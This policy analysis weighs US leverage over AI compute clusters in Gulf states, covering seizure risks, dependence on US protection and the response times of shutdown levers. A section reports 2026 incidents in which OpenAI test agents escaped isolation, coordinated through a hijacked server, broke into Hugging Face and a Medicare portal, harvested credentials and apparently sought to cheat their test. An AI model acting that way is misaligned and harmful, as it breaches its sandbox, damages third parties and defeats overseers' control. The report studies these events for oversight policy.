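Each takeover depended on particular features of the asset, and an AI cluster shares only some of them.

| Feature | Oil field | AI cluster | Whom the difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful life | Decades | A few years at the frontier | Washington, in a long dispute |
| Using the output | Any refinery can | Needs software, skilled people and sometimes keys | Washington |
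| Replacing the machines | Many suppliers | Almost all from American companies | Washington |
| Delivering the output | Fleets of tankers | A cable, or no delivery at all | The host |
| Copying the product | Impossible | Quick and cheap, once someone has a readable copy | The host |
| Suing the buyers | Possible, with mixed results | Difficult to prove what they bought | The host |

The short life of chips does the most to weaken the obsolescing bargain. Iran's oil stayed in the ground during the boycott, and Iran could still sell it in 1957. A chip left idle for a year loses that year's work for good, and newer chips overtake it in the meantime. A host that seizes a cluster therefore cannot wait for its opponents to give up, as Libya could. The American owner also has less to lose as the chips age, whereas Anglo-Iranian stood to lose decades of profits.

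This advantage comes too slowly to affect a run already in progress. Chip ageing might even encourage the host to act early, since the cluster is worth more now than it will be later.

Software and skills are the main reason to expect a host to gain less from seizing a cluster than from seizing an oil field. Crude oil from a confiscated well sells for about as much as any other crude, perhaps with a discount for legal risk. For a cluster, *e* could range from almost nothing, if the company had locked the weights and closed the accounts, to nearly everything, if the host had already copied the weights, code and keys.

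The United States also has a tighter hold on the supply of AI hardware than the oil companies ever had on their industry. In the 1970s Iraq could turn to the Soviet Union for rigs, engineers and customers, but China cannot yet supply the Gulf with comparable numbers of chips. CSIS points out that compute, unlike an oil field, cannot be captured in a single place and depends on several chokepoints, such as chips, software, energy and data centers. The host country controls the energy and data centers, so this point helps explain the disagreement over location but does not settle it.

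Whether a boycott of a seized cluster would work depends on how the cluster's output leaves the country. Iran's 1950 oil production would have filled roughly 2,000 tanker loads at the time, and the British navy had to stop only one tanker to frighten off most of the others. But a host country could use a copied model at home, as Iran used its own petrol, without any foreign customer or shipowner taking part.

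A developer whose model was copied could also go on selling it, whereas BP could not sell Libya's oil after 1971. The developer might therefore resist less than BP did, especially if it wanted to keep other business in the region. Libya could compensate Texaco with crude oil, and Russian airlines could pay for the jets, but the US government would be worried about a second user of the model, and compensation would not fix that because the host would still have the weights.

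Lawsuits against buyers would be much weaker for AI than they were for oil. A tanker of oil from Sarir had papers and a known origin, and Libya's customers still won most of the cases. If an Emirati company sold answers from a stolen American model, its customers would see only text, and the developer would have to show that the text came from its weights. Developers can sometimes recognise their own model from its habits or from hidden patterns trained into it, but a host could alter these with further training. If the host trained its own model on seized chips, the model's output would carry no trace of the chips.

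Seized chips are easier to pursue than their output, because each chip has a secret key that identifies it. A chip that turned up in another country would be as recognisable as one of the disputed Russian jets landing in Istanbul. Russia responded to that risk by flying the jets only at home and to friendly countries. A host could avoid the same risk easily, because the chips in a cluster never have to leave the building.

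## Whether dependence on US protection and chips would make Gulf states comply

If the Emirati government seized a cluster, it could keep the chips out of reach of foreign courts, but it would still need American missiles to defend the site. The American Patriot and THAAD systems are among the main parts of the country's defence against ballistic missiles, according to Defence24's *Can the UAE protect its economy from missile and drone attacks?* (2026). People who think the location of compute is secondary can therefore accept that the host controls the site and still expect it to comply with US demands, because they think it values American protection more than any cluster.

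### When dependence produces obedience

The calculation a host makes about losing chip deliveries extends to American support as a whole. Let *D* be what the country would lose if the United States withdrew its forces and arms as well as its chips, and *A* the part of that loss that other suppliers could make good. If *p* is again the chance that Washington would carry out its threat, and *S* is the gain from refusing, a Gulf ruler complies when

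*p* × (*D* − *A*) > *S*

If he values American support at 100, thinks others could replace 30 of it and puts the chance of losing it at 20%, refusing costs him an expected 14. He would give in over something worth 10 to him and refuse over something worth 20, although he depends on the United States equally in both cases. Heavy dependence is therefore not enough to ensure obedience. The argument also needs these conditions:

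- The ruler believes that Washington would carry out its threat.
- He knows exactly what Washington wants, and expects the threat to end once he has done it.
- He would gain less by refusing than he stands to lose.
- He has no other supplier that could replace most of what he would lose.

A US threat needs a clear demand. Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) argues that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance that complying will prevent the punishment. A Gulf ruler who expects Washington to punish him anyway, or to follow one demand with another, has little reason to give in.

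### What Washington has promised

The United States has no mutual defence treaty with the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar. It has given each of them something weaker.

| Country | Formal status | Main assurance | What binds Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Major Defense Partner since September 2024 | A framework agreement on joint operations and arms sales | No published promise to defend the country |
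| Saudi Arabia | Major non-NATO ally since November 2025 | The Strategic Defense Agreement | Unclear, because the text is not public |
| Qatar | Major non-NATO ally since 2022 | An executive order promising to respond to an attack | The order, until a president changes it. Qatar cannot enforce it |

Only India shares the UAE's status. In *UAE Welcomes US Decision to Advance Export Control Designation*, Al Otaiba (2026), the Emirati ambassador in Washington, takes this as proof of trust. The status makes military cooperation easier but does not oblige American forces to fight for Abu Dhabi. The UAE's practical dependence on the US is clearer. It flies American F-16s and Apache helicopters, and US forces have long used Al Dhafra air base near Abu Dhabi. In October 2026 the State Department approved a possible $1.041 billion sale of up to 10,000 kits that turn unguided rockets into laser-guided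 ones.

Saudi Arabia's agreement came with a large arms package. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) lists nearly 300 tanks, future deliveries of F-35 fighters and Saudi payments to help cover American costs. The agreement also gives US forces wider access rights, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, but the two governments did not release the text, according to the Middle East Institute. Saudi Arabia's status as a major non-NATO ally brings privileges but no security commitment, according to Daily Sabah's *US designates Saudi major non-NATO ally as MBS visits Washington*.

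Qatar has the most explicit US promise of protection. Trump signed it on 29 September 2025, three weeks after Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha. Under the order, *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (Federal Register, 2025), the United States will treat an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own security and respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones if necessary. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. CSIS's *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* calls the guarantee unprecedented for an Arab country but easy for the next president to reverse.

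A president can withdraw a loose promise of protection without consulting Congress or breaking a treaty, so Washington can easily threaten to do so. For the same reason, Gulf governments value the promise less. Qatar hosted the largest American base in the region when Israel attacked its capital, so its rulers have seen that close military ties with Washington do not guarantee their safety.

### Five past tests

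Gulf governments have often had to choose between an American request and their own preferences. The table gives five prominent cases.

| Case | What Washington wanted | What the state relied on | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil embargo, 1973–74 | Saudi Arabia, Abu Dhabi and others to resume oil shipments | American oil companies, arms and military training | They refused for five months. Relations then became closer |
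| F-35 sale to the UAE, 2021 | Removal of Huawei from the phone network, and limits on use of the jets | American arms and protection | The UAE kept Huawei, suspended the talks and bought French jets |
| G42's Chinese ties, 2023–24 | An end to G42's Chinese investments and equipment | Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's money | G42 complied, though another Emirati state-linked fund reportedly took over the investments |
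| OPEC+ cut, October 2022 | A delay of about a month | American arms and protection | Saudi Arabia refused, and the punishment Biden had promised did not follow |
| Sanctions on Russia, since 2022 | An end to the UAE's trade and banking for Russian firms | Access to the dollar and Western banks | Many banks complied. Traders went on supplying Russia |

In October 1973, the United States flew arms to Israel during its war with its Arab neighbours. Abu Dhabi stopped shipping oil to America on 18 October, and Saudi Arabia followed two days later. In November, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger warned that Washington might take countermeasures. The Saudi oil minister replied that the kingdom could cut its output by 80%, and would blow up some of its own fields if the Americans used force. Most of the producers lifted the embargo in March 1974, after Kissinger had negotiated a partial Israeli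 withdrawal from Egyptian territory. That June, less than a year after Saudi Arabia had publicly defied its main protector, the two governments signed an agreement to work together more closely on economic and military matters.

The 2022 dispute went much the same way. President Biden visited Saudi Arabia in July, hoping for more oil. In October the kingdom and its partners in OPEC+, a group of oil exporters that includes Russia, announced a production cut of 2 million barrels a day, although American officials had asked for a delay of about a month. Biden said there would be consequences, but in November his administration told a US court that the Saudi crown prince had immunity from a lawsuit over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. It later negotiated with him over a defence pact.

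The F-35 case was a dispute over control of jets the UAE had agreed to buy. In January 2021 it signed a $23 billion deal for up to 50 of them, along with drones and munitions. Biden's officials then pressed it to remove Huawei's equipment, which they feared would let China spy on the aircraft. The UAE suspended the talks that December and ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France. An Emirati official blamed the cost, technical requirements and restrictions on how the UAE could operate the jets. A shutdown mechanism in AI chips would raise the same objection about operating restrictions.

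G42 gave way because Washington asked one company to do specific things in return for chips nobody else could supply. In November 2023, G42 sold its stakes in three Chinese technology firms, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. But CSIS gives several reasons to doubt that G42 really broke with China. A G42 representative admitted that much of the Chinese hardware it scrapped had already lost much of its value. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the investments had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund also overseen by G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon. And China, which usually retaliates, did not object in public, which could suggest a quiet understanding with the UAE.

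Compliance with the sanctions on Russia split more clearly, between banks and small traders. In February 2023 the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on MTS Bank, a Russian bank with a new branch in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirati central bank cancelled the branch's licence the next month. After Biden threatened in December 2023 to cut off foreign banks that helped Russia's arms industry, banks in the UAE began refusing payments and closing Russian clients' accounts. The threat was credible because losing access to dollars can ruin a bank, and Washington could carry it out without punishing the Emirati state. Small traders had much less to lose and went on sending aircraft parts to Russia.

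In these cases, Gulf states complied when Washington asked a particular company to do a particular thing and could hurt that company with little harm to itself. They refused when the request affected the state's main income or its control of its own equipment. Refusing together was also easier, because Washington could not punish all its oil suppliers at once. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have sometimes coordinated on oil but are competing to build AI infrastructure, which weakens their bargaining position with technology suppliers.

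Saudi Arabia's treatment of Huawei fits this pattern less well. Washington has pressed Riyadh since 2019 about Huawei's part in the Saudi phone network. The equipment is still there, yet the kingdom has received American AI chips. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* suggests that the US-Saudi relationship may be too large for Washington to impose the conditions that G42 accepted.

Five famous disputes cannot establish a rule, since quiet compliance rarely makes the news. Washington also never seriously threatened to withdraw its protection in the cases where a Gulf state refused. Gulf rulers may have learned that such a threat is unlikely, but these cases provide little evidence of what a ruler would do if Washington made one.

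### What Washington needs from the Gulf

The United States would also lose something in a break with its Gulf partners, which lowers *p*. Much of the loss would be financial. The UAE has announced $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States over ten years, and its ambassador says the plan is ahead of schedule, according to The National's *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says* (2026). Saudi Arabia raised its own pledge from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion in November 2025. The Middle East Institute doubts that figure, because the kingdom's economy produces about $1.25 trillion a year and its sovereign wealth fund is already cutting back some foreign investments. The payments might take decades. If the pledges lapsed, a president could lose less than the announced sums, but he would have to explain the loss of deals he had boasted about.

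Gulf money matters more to the AI companies. EnterpriseAM reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has also invested in Anthropic. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, its prospectus named no Gulf investor, because none had reached the 5% that requires disclosure. Existing investors expected the company to be worth $1.5 trillion, so a stake just under 5% would be worth about $75 billion. Shareholders of that size cannot direct the company, but its managers would care if they sold in protest. Gulf investors' influence should weaken as the AI companies gain access to public stock markets.

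The half-billion-dollar Emirati stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture amounts to 49% of the company. Democratic lawmakers promised that if they won Congress, which they did in November, they would investigate whether the stake affected chip approvals. The hearings may make it harder for Trump to do the UAE further favours. They could also make a threat to the UAE look like an effort to prove his independence, though Emirati officials would know how much he stood to lose.

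Washington has needed the Gulf most for the war with Iran. For decades, American forces operated across the region from fairly safe bases in the Gulf. AGSI's *U.S. Bases in the Gulf Have Lost Their Sanctuary* (2026) reports that Iran's attacks in 2026 flattened trailers and cut a radar installation in two at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, and severely damaged the US naval base in Bahrain. Ships that had relied on Bahrain had to go to Diego Garcia, more than 2,000 miles away. By 16 October the war had cost an estimated $47.1 billion, not counting at least $5 billion of damage to bases.

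The US could threaten to withhold interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles. This would alarm Gulf states, which cannot easily buy equivalents elsewhere. But American troops on Gulf bases rely on the same defences, so leaving Abu Dhabi short of interceptors would endanger them too. The US may also have few interceptors to spare, because the war used up between half and two-thirds of its stock of some types, and replacing them could take at least five years.

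### Who was leveraging whom in July 2026

When BIS lifted most of the UAE's chip restrictions, one of the reasons it gave in the Federal Register was that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American name for the campaign against Iran. Al Otaiba similarly told the US-UAE Business Council in October that Emirati-operated American aircraft had been a key link in the network that protected US personnel.

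On one reading, the UAE used the war to get US chip restrictions lifted. It had waited more than a year for chips under the May 2025 agreement, and its leaders were growing frustrated when the United States needed help against Iran. Just Security found no visible Emirati concessions on China or Russia in return. Saudi Arabia, which also hosts American forces and suffered Iranian attacks, received no comparable upgrade.

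The opposite reading is that the UAE had already made large concessions to get the upgrade. It had supported a war that brought missiles down on its own cities, pledged a huge sum to the American economy and cut G42's public ties to Chinese companies. A government that does all this to buy a product it cannot make has little power to set terms. The upgrade also left the UAE more dependent on American chips.

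The evidence fits bargaining better than it fits either side giving orders. In an AI crisis, the Emirati government would probably respond to an American demand by asking for something in return, such as a permanent version of G42's temporary approval, or access to the model. The president might consider that a small concession. But such a deal depends on Emirati consent, and if Washington rewards that consent once, the UAE will expect a reward the next time.

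### How the war changed the alternatives

Gulf governments began looking for other protectors years before the attacks of 2026. In 2019 a strike on Saudi oil facilities briefly halted nearly half of the kingdom's output, and the United States did little in response. *In America First era, Persian Gulf States are beefing up security* (Freer, 2026) describes what Gulf states did next as hedging rather than abandoning the United States. Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan in September 2025. In August 2026 the two countries and Türkiye signed the Makkah Joint Defence Agreement, which treats an attack on one as an attack on all.

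The UAE has turned to France, which has kept a naval base in Abu Dhabi since 2009. The two countries' presidents attended the signing of a new defence partnership on 20 October 2026, according to *Presidentes dos Emirados e da França acompanham formalização de parceria estratégica* (2026) from WAM, the Emirati state news agency.

None of these partners can replace the United States. France makes good fighters and air defence missiles but would struggle to supply them on the American scale, and Pakistan has to guard against its own enemies. ABNA24's *Persian Gulf Arab States Seek New Security Arrangements as US Guarantees Falter*, an Iranian agency's summary of a New York Times report, says that the Gulf states have no single alternative guarantor and that China and Russia did not come to their aid. This admission is more useful because the agency has an obvious interest in American failure.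 In the formula's terms, *A* has risen a little since 2019 but is still much smaller than *D*.

The greater risk to American leverage is that the United States may leave for its own reasons. Al Majalla's *Could the US pull its forces from the Gulf?* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a former commander of US forces in the region, said in September that the Gulf bases were "no longer viable". Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a group that favours a smaller American military role abroad, has proposed closing the bases in all three countries, as well as in Bahrain and Kuwait, while keeping some access. Washington has not decided on a full withdrawal. If it did withdraw fully, it could no longer threaten to remove the troops as a punishment, though the Gulf states' American aircraft and air defences would still need American parts.

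Weakened protection can also make a ruler more cautious, since a country that Iran attacked this year may stay with a disappointing protector while it looks for a better one. Salem (2026), in *The US will remain central to Gulf and Arab security*, expects Washington to keep its central role on different terms, with Gulf states diversifying their partnerships and relying more on diplomacy.

### A ruler who believes the machine is decisive

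The dependence argument is weakest if a ruler thinks the model in his country could change the balance of power. Abu Dhabi's decision-makers may be unusually ready to think so. A foreign official told the CSIS researchers that several Emirati leaders were "true believers" in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work. The same official said Sheikh Tahnoon thinks that AI will soon be able to do any human job and that this will be an economic and national security revolution. This evidence is second-hand, and Tahnoon has said nothing publicly on the subject. His investments are consistent with this belief, but the hope of profit could also explain them.

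The ruler in the earlier example values American support at 100 and could replace 30 of it, so he would lose 70 if Washington withdrew it. If he thinks there is a 5% chance that the finished model would be worth 1,000 to his country, *S* is 50, and he will comply only if he is more than 71% sure that Washington would carry out its threat. After 1973 and 2022, few Gulf rulers would be that sure.

This assumes that he could finish the run and use the result. If the company held the decryption keys in the United States and its engineers had left, he might put his chance of success at one in five. *S* would then fall to 10, and a 15% chance of losing American support would be enough to make him comply. Technical controls therefore make diplomatic pressure more effective, because they reduce what a host can gain by resisting it. A company that leaves its keys on site makes the president's pressure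 less effective, even if it doesn't know about that pressure.

In 2025, Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* warned that if AI became important enough, Gulf states might freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. It did not estimate how likely this was.

### A ruler who thinks Washington is exaggerating

The ruler might instead not believe the president. The president would be asking a partner to stop an expensive project because of what American officials had learned about a model, and he might be unwilling to share the evidence. Emirati officials would remember the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 and how quickly the Commerce Department dropped its June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models. They might suspect that Washington wanted to protect its lead or help a competitor of the tenant.

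Gulf governments would look first at what the US was doing at home. If similar runs continued in Texas, the demand would look like an attempt to keep the best models out of the Gulf. If the president had stopped those runs too, his reasons would be much easier to believe. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 would help his case, because they show that American companies have given up valuable work over the behaviour of their own models.

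Whether the UAE would comply also depends on the kind of danger. If the model might escape its developers' control or attack computer networks, the UAE would be among the first places at risk, and its government would have its own reasons to switch off the electricity. It would have no such reasons if the US president was worried that the model would give the Emirati state too much power. The UAE's ruler might then agree with Washington about what the model could do and want to keep it for that reason.

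A Gulf state might also comply only in part. After G42 divested its Chinese investments, they reportedly stayed under the same chairman's oversight. In 2021 the UAE halted construction that American officials suspected was for a Chinese military facility at a port near Abu Dhabi, but work may have resumed, according to leaked US intelligence documents published in 2023. A host state could stop a training run on request, let American inspectors see the idle machines, and keep a checkpoint somewhere else.

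### The case for expecting compliance

People who expect the Gulf states to comply can answer much of this. In 1973 Washington was asking Arab governments to give up their strongest weapon during a war, and in 2022 it was asking Saudi Arabia to risk its main source of income. Stopping an American tenant's training run would cost the UAE very little. Losing a month's rent on 35,000 Blackwells would cost G42 about $75 million, or 7% of the price of the rocket kits the UAE might buy from Washington, and the tenant might keep paying anyway. If the alarm proved false, the company could resume the run from its saved checkpoints.

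The threat would also be more believable than in the past. Saudi Arabia was right to doubt that Biden would end an 80-year partnership over oil, because he could live with more expensive petrol. A president who thought a model might disable American power grids would care far more. The belief that the model was so powerful would make it valuable to a Gulf ruler, but it would also make Washington more willing to punish him for keeping it, and he would have to weigh both. He would be taking this risk while Iran was a threat and his air defences needed American resupply.

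Al Otaiba told the business council that the UAE would never put American trust at risk. An ambassador would tell investors that whatever his government intended, but the UAE's record on AI gives his claim some support. The UAE gave up more to satisfy Washington over AI than over phone networks, fighter jets or Russia, because its plans for an economy after oil depend on American chips.

Dependence on US protection and chips is a good reason to expect the UAE to stop an American company's run if the president asks early, explains why and offers something in return. It is a less convincing reason when G42 has trained the model for itself, because the Emirati state would lose its own work. It also doesn't rule out a secret copy of the weights.

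The US and the UAE could settle part of the problem before a crisis. An agreement could say who may ask for a shutdown, how quickly the UAE must respond, what evidence Washington will share and who pays for the downtime. The ruler would then know what he had to do and what he would receive in return. No published agreement between Washington and a Gulf state contains such terms.

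## How the speed of a crisis changes which lever works

An agreement on shutdowns would be useless if nobody noticed the danger in time. A lever, whether it is a command from California or a switch in Abu Dhabi, helps only if the people who control it finish four steps before the harm is done:

*time to detect* + *time to decide* + *time to order* + *time to take effect* < *time until the harm is done*

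The time available to respond starts running when the dangerous activity begins, which may be long before anyone hears of it. If a model needs ten days to do serious damage and an engineer can cancel its job in ten minutes, an engineer who learns of the problem on the ninth day can spend most of a day checking the facts, but one who learns of it on the eleventh can only limit later damage. Arguments about foreign clusters mostly concern the last two steps, but in the best-documented incidents of 2026 the first two took days or months.

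### Two incidents that OpenAI noticed late

On 27 June 2026 a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about autonomous AI agents that were probing the company's research network. The agents were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation from one another, but they had turned a software package server into a message board. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the staff on call traced the alert to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

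A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, closed the holes it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again within a day, and early on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI asked it the next day, as an ordinary customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they connected the two events.

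Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' transcripts. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody at OpenAI stopped them. The attack faded on 12 July because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every coordinator the investigators identified, and because it had produced little that helped the agents cheat on their test. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so the times given for those steps come from the company alone. The times embarrass OpenAI, which is some reason to believe them.

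OpenAI took much longer to notice a smaller intrusion in Australia. On 18 June, an unreleased model researching medical spending got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia. OpenAI found this only because the Hugging Face attack made it review older runs, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It reported the access 84 days after it happened, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

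Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the later delays in a timeline drawn from documents released in the Australian parliament. OpenAI sent its e-mail to an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff saw it almost 36 hours later, spent the following Monday and Tuesday confirming the flaw, and took the portal offline that Tuesday evening.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
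|---|---|---|
| Agents get in | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learns that its agents did it | 20 July, after 9 days | By 12 August, after 55 days |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September, 29 days later |
| The victim closes the gap | Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in on 16 July | 15 September, 5 days after the e-mail |
| The head of government's office learns | Not public | 19 September, 9 days after the e-mail |

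The Australian officials rated the incident as low in impact and would probably have moved faster if a hospital system had failed. But 55 of the days passed before OpenAI had recorded the incident, and greater urgency from officials could not have shortened that delay. There may be other cases. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

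A president would face a further delay because he usually depends on the company to tell him about an incident. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the attack, The National (2026) could not establish whether the company had notified the White House or federal cyber agencies. Nolan (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had confirmed another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki site, only after Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

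OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of what its models write as they reason. It claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, though recognising a known attack in old records is easier than recognising a new kind of attack as it happens.

### How quickly harm can follow

The agents took about two and a half days to get from their first message on the rebuilt server to Hugging Face's private data. They then took less than 13 hours to go from running a command on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several of its clusters.

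The same thing happened inside OpenAI on 19 July. The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account.

A crisis might also develop quickly if AI systems took over AI research, because a model could then improve faster than officials could respond. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The system can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still set the priorities.

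*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such progress could speed itself up. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms. The paper defines this acceleration as self-sustaining if the rate of progress keeps rising even when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

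They measure capability with an index from Epoch AI that combines many tests. They estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points. Each additional point has recently made AI research about 9% more productive, so a 1% improvement adds about 0.6% to research productivity (0.065 × 9). If 1% more research brings roughly 1% better algorithms, each round of improvement is smaller than the last, and progress slows unless companies add people and chips. They calculate that each round would be about as large as the last if each point made research 15% more productive.

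Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be strengthening. The 9% is a rough figure based on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Surveys by METR put the gain from AI tools at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic staff reported about four times for one model. Cunningham and colleagues call such numbers hard to interpret. The loop could weaken if researchers ran short of chips for experiments or if AI systems remained poor at choosing what to study.

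On this evidence, a model is unlikely to get far ahead of its developers overnight. The faster danger now is that agents misuse the abilities they already have, as they did in July. If the research loop strengthens, there will also be less time before harm occurs in disputes over training runs, but governments will probably need just as long to decide what to do.

### How long each lever takes

The times in the table run from when somebody gives an order, so they exclude the time needed for detection and decision. "Measured" times come from real events, and "estimated" times are inferred from how the equipment or the institution works.

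| Lever | Time from order to effect | Measured or estimated | Shortest crisis in which it could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| American tenant or operator cancels a job | Minutes for one job. Ten days to find and stop every copy of a model | Minutes: estimated. Ten days: measured at OpenAI, July 2026 | Hours |
| Host cuts the power | Minutes at the grid, then hours on generators | Estimated | Hours |
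| Company withholds decryption keys | Until the next restart, about three hours at Meta's failure rate | Estimated from measured failures | Hours |
| Stop signal in the chips | Minutes | Estimated. No such feature exists | None today |
| Expiring permission in the chips | Up to the length of the permission, perhaps 1 to 30 days | Estimated. No such feature exists | None today |
| Pressure on the host government | Minutes if it agrees at once. Five months in the 1973–74 oil embargo | Minutes: estimated. Five months: measured | Hours, or months if it refuses |
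| Commerce Department letter to an American company | The same day | Measured for Anthropic's withdrawal of two models, June 2026 | Days |
| Military strike | One day from the start of the war to the first damage at Amazon's sites | Measured, without the time for planning | Days |
| Notice to American staff | Five days | Measured at Chinese chip plants, 2022 | Weeks |
| Sanctions on one company in the host country | About a month | Measured for a Russian bank's branch in Abu Dhabi, 2023 | Months |
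| Penalties for a blocked inspection | About four months | Minimum under BIS policy | Months |
| Lawsuits | Hours for a temporary order against an American company. About two months for the steel mills ruling and over three years for the jets in Russia | Hours: estimated. The rest: measured | Days at home, years abroad |
| Refusal of spare parts | Months on existing stock, then perhaps 5% of the chips a year | Estimated | Years |
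| Refusal of new chips | The next shipment stops at once. The cluster loses 60% to 80% of its standing in a year | Estimated | A year or two |

None of the measured times comes from an attempt to halt a cluster abroad. Anthropic withdrew its models from customers the day the letter arrived, but it was cooperating and controlled the servers. The times for the two fastest levers against a run in Abu Dhabi, a remote cancellation and a power cut, are mostly estimates.

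### Agents out of control for hours

Suppose agents running on the Abu Dhabi cluster start breaking into other companies' systems as quickly as they did in July, and the worst damage comes within 13 hours. If the tenant needed eight days to notice, as OpenAI did, no lever in the table would help. If an alert sounded at the start and the tenant took five and a half hours to act, it would act with more than seven hours left. OpenAI now aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign and allows up to 30 minutes more to rule out a false alarm. A tenant that worked as fast could stop the agents in little more than an hour.

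American law would contribute almost nothing in this case. Officials would first have to hear about the attack, agree on the facts and draft an order, and by then the company would have either stopped the agents or failed to. Washington would benefit from the company's speed only because the company also wants the agents stopped.

The host could also act within the 13 hours, but someone would have to phone to tell it that something was wrong, because a hall full of misbehaving agents uses electricity much like any other busy hall. If the utility cut the supply, the generators could keep the agents running for hours, so somebody on site would have to switch off the generators too.

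Unlike a remote command, a power cut does not depend on the company's own software. On 19 July the agents held administrator rights in the system that runs OpenAI's test machines. OpenAI does not report that they tried to resist a shutdown, but agents with such rights might be able to hide a job or restart it. On 23 July OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down all work on the family of models involved, but on 29 July they found one more version still running. Cutting the power and the generators stops every job in the building, including any that staff have not found.

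Shutting down a model where it is running would not stop a copy running elsewhere. In July the weights stayed where they were, and the agents controlled Hugging Face's machines through small programs that checked for new instructions every five seconds. Shutting down the agents would have stopped the commands, though somebody would still have had to remove the programs.

### A dispute of weeks over a training run

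In a slower crisis, American officials might believe that a model with three weeks of training left would be dangerous, while the tenant disagreed or was unsure. Detection would be over, and most of the time would go to deciding what to do. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that fully investigating misbehaving agents, including finding root causes, could take weeks or months. Narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on the Hugging Face attack 36 days after OpenAI disclosed it. A training run with three weeks left at the time of disclosure would have ended 15 days before the reports came out.

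A president who waited for a complete account would therefore get it too late. If he ordered a pause first and investigated afterwards, American law would have enough time to work. The order could reach the company's headquarters on the first day, and engineers could cancel the training run and lock the checkpoints that evening. The company might sue, but it would have to stop unless a judge intervened. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic lasted 18 days, and a pause of that length would delay a run without ending it.

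A dispute that lasts weeks also gives an opposed host time to prepare. A full checkpoint of a large model takes less than three hours to copy over an ordinary server connection, so a host that heard about the dispute on the second day could have a copy by the third if the company had left the checkpoint readable. An American order is most effective if the company obeys it before the dispute becomes public.

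If G42 were training its own model, the remaining levers would barely have time to work in three weeks. Americans on the staff might leave within five days of a notice, and the run might then continue for a couple of weeks before it hit a fault their colleagues could not repair. That would take about 19 of the 21 days, but both estimates are rough, and the run could easily finish first. Sanctions on the company would probably take longer, since the Emirati central bank needed about a month to close the Russian bank's branch. Only the Emirati government could reliably stop the run in time.

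### A standoff of months with the host in control

Once the host government has seized the site and cut its outside connection, Washington knows immediately, and both governments can deliberate for as long as they like. Washington's slow levers then have time to work, but their usefulness depends on which harm the president wants to prevent.

A host that has already copied a model could use it to do harm with only a few thousand chips and no further help from America. Refusing to supply spare parts would not affect this. Withholding the decryption keys would prevent it, as long as the host had no readable copy and the company kept refusing to release the keys.

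If the US fears that the host will train its own model, it has a little more time. The host might need a month to wipe and reconfigure the machines, and then about 18 days of computing to match the largest Llama 3 model of 2024. In those seven weeks, ordinary failures would disable only about 1% of the cluster's chips, so a parts embargo would take effect years too late. The shortage of experienced researchers would delay the host more than the embargo. A readable copy of a model that can do research tasks might replace some of them, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that a lack of computing power for experiments can also limit research, and a cut-off cluster has a fixed amount.

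If he fears being overtaken over several years, refusing to supply the host with new chips easily passes the test, because its cluster would fall further behind each year.

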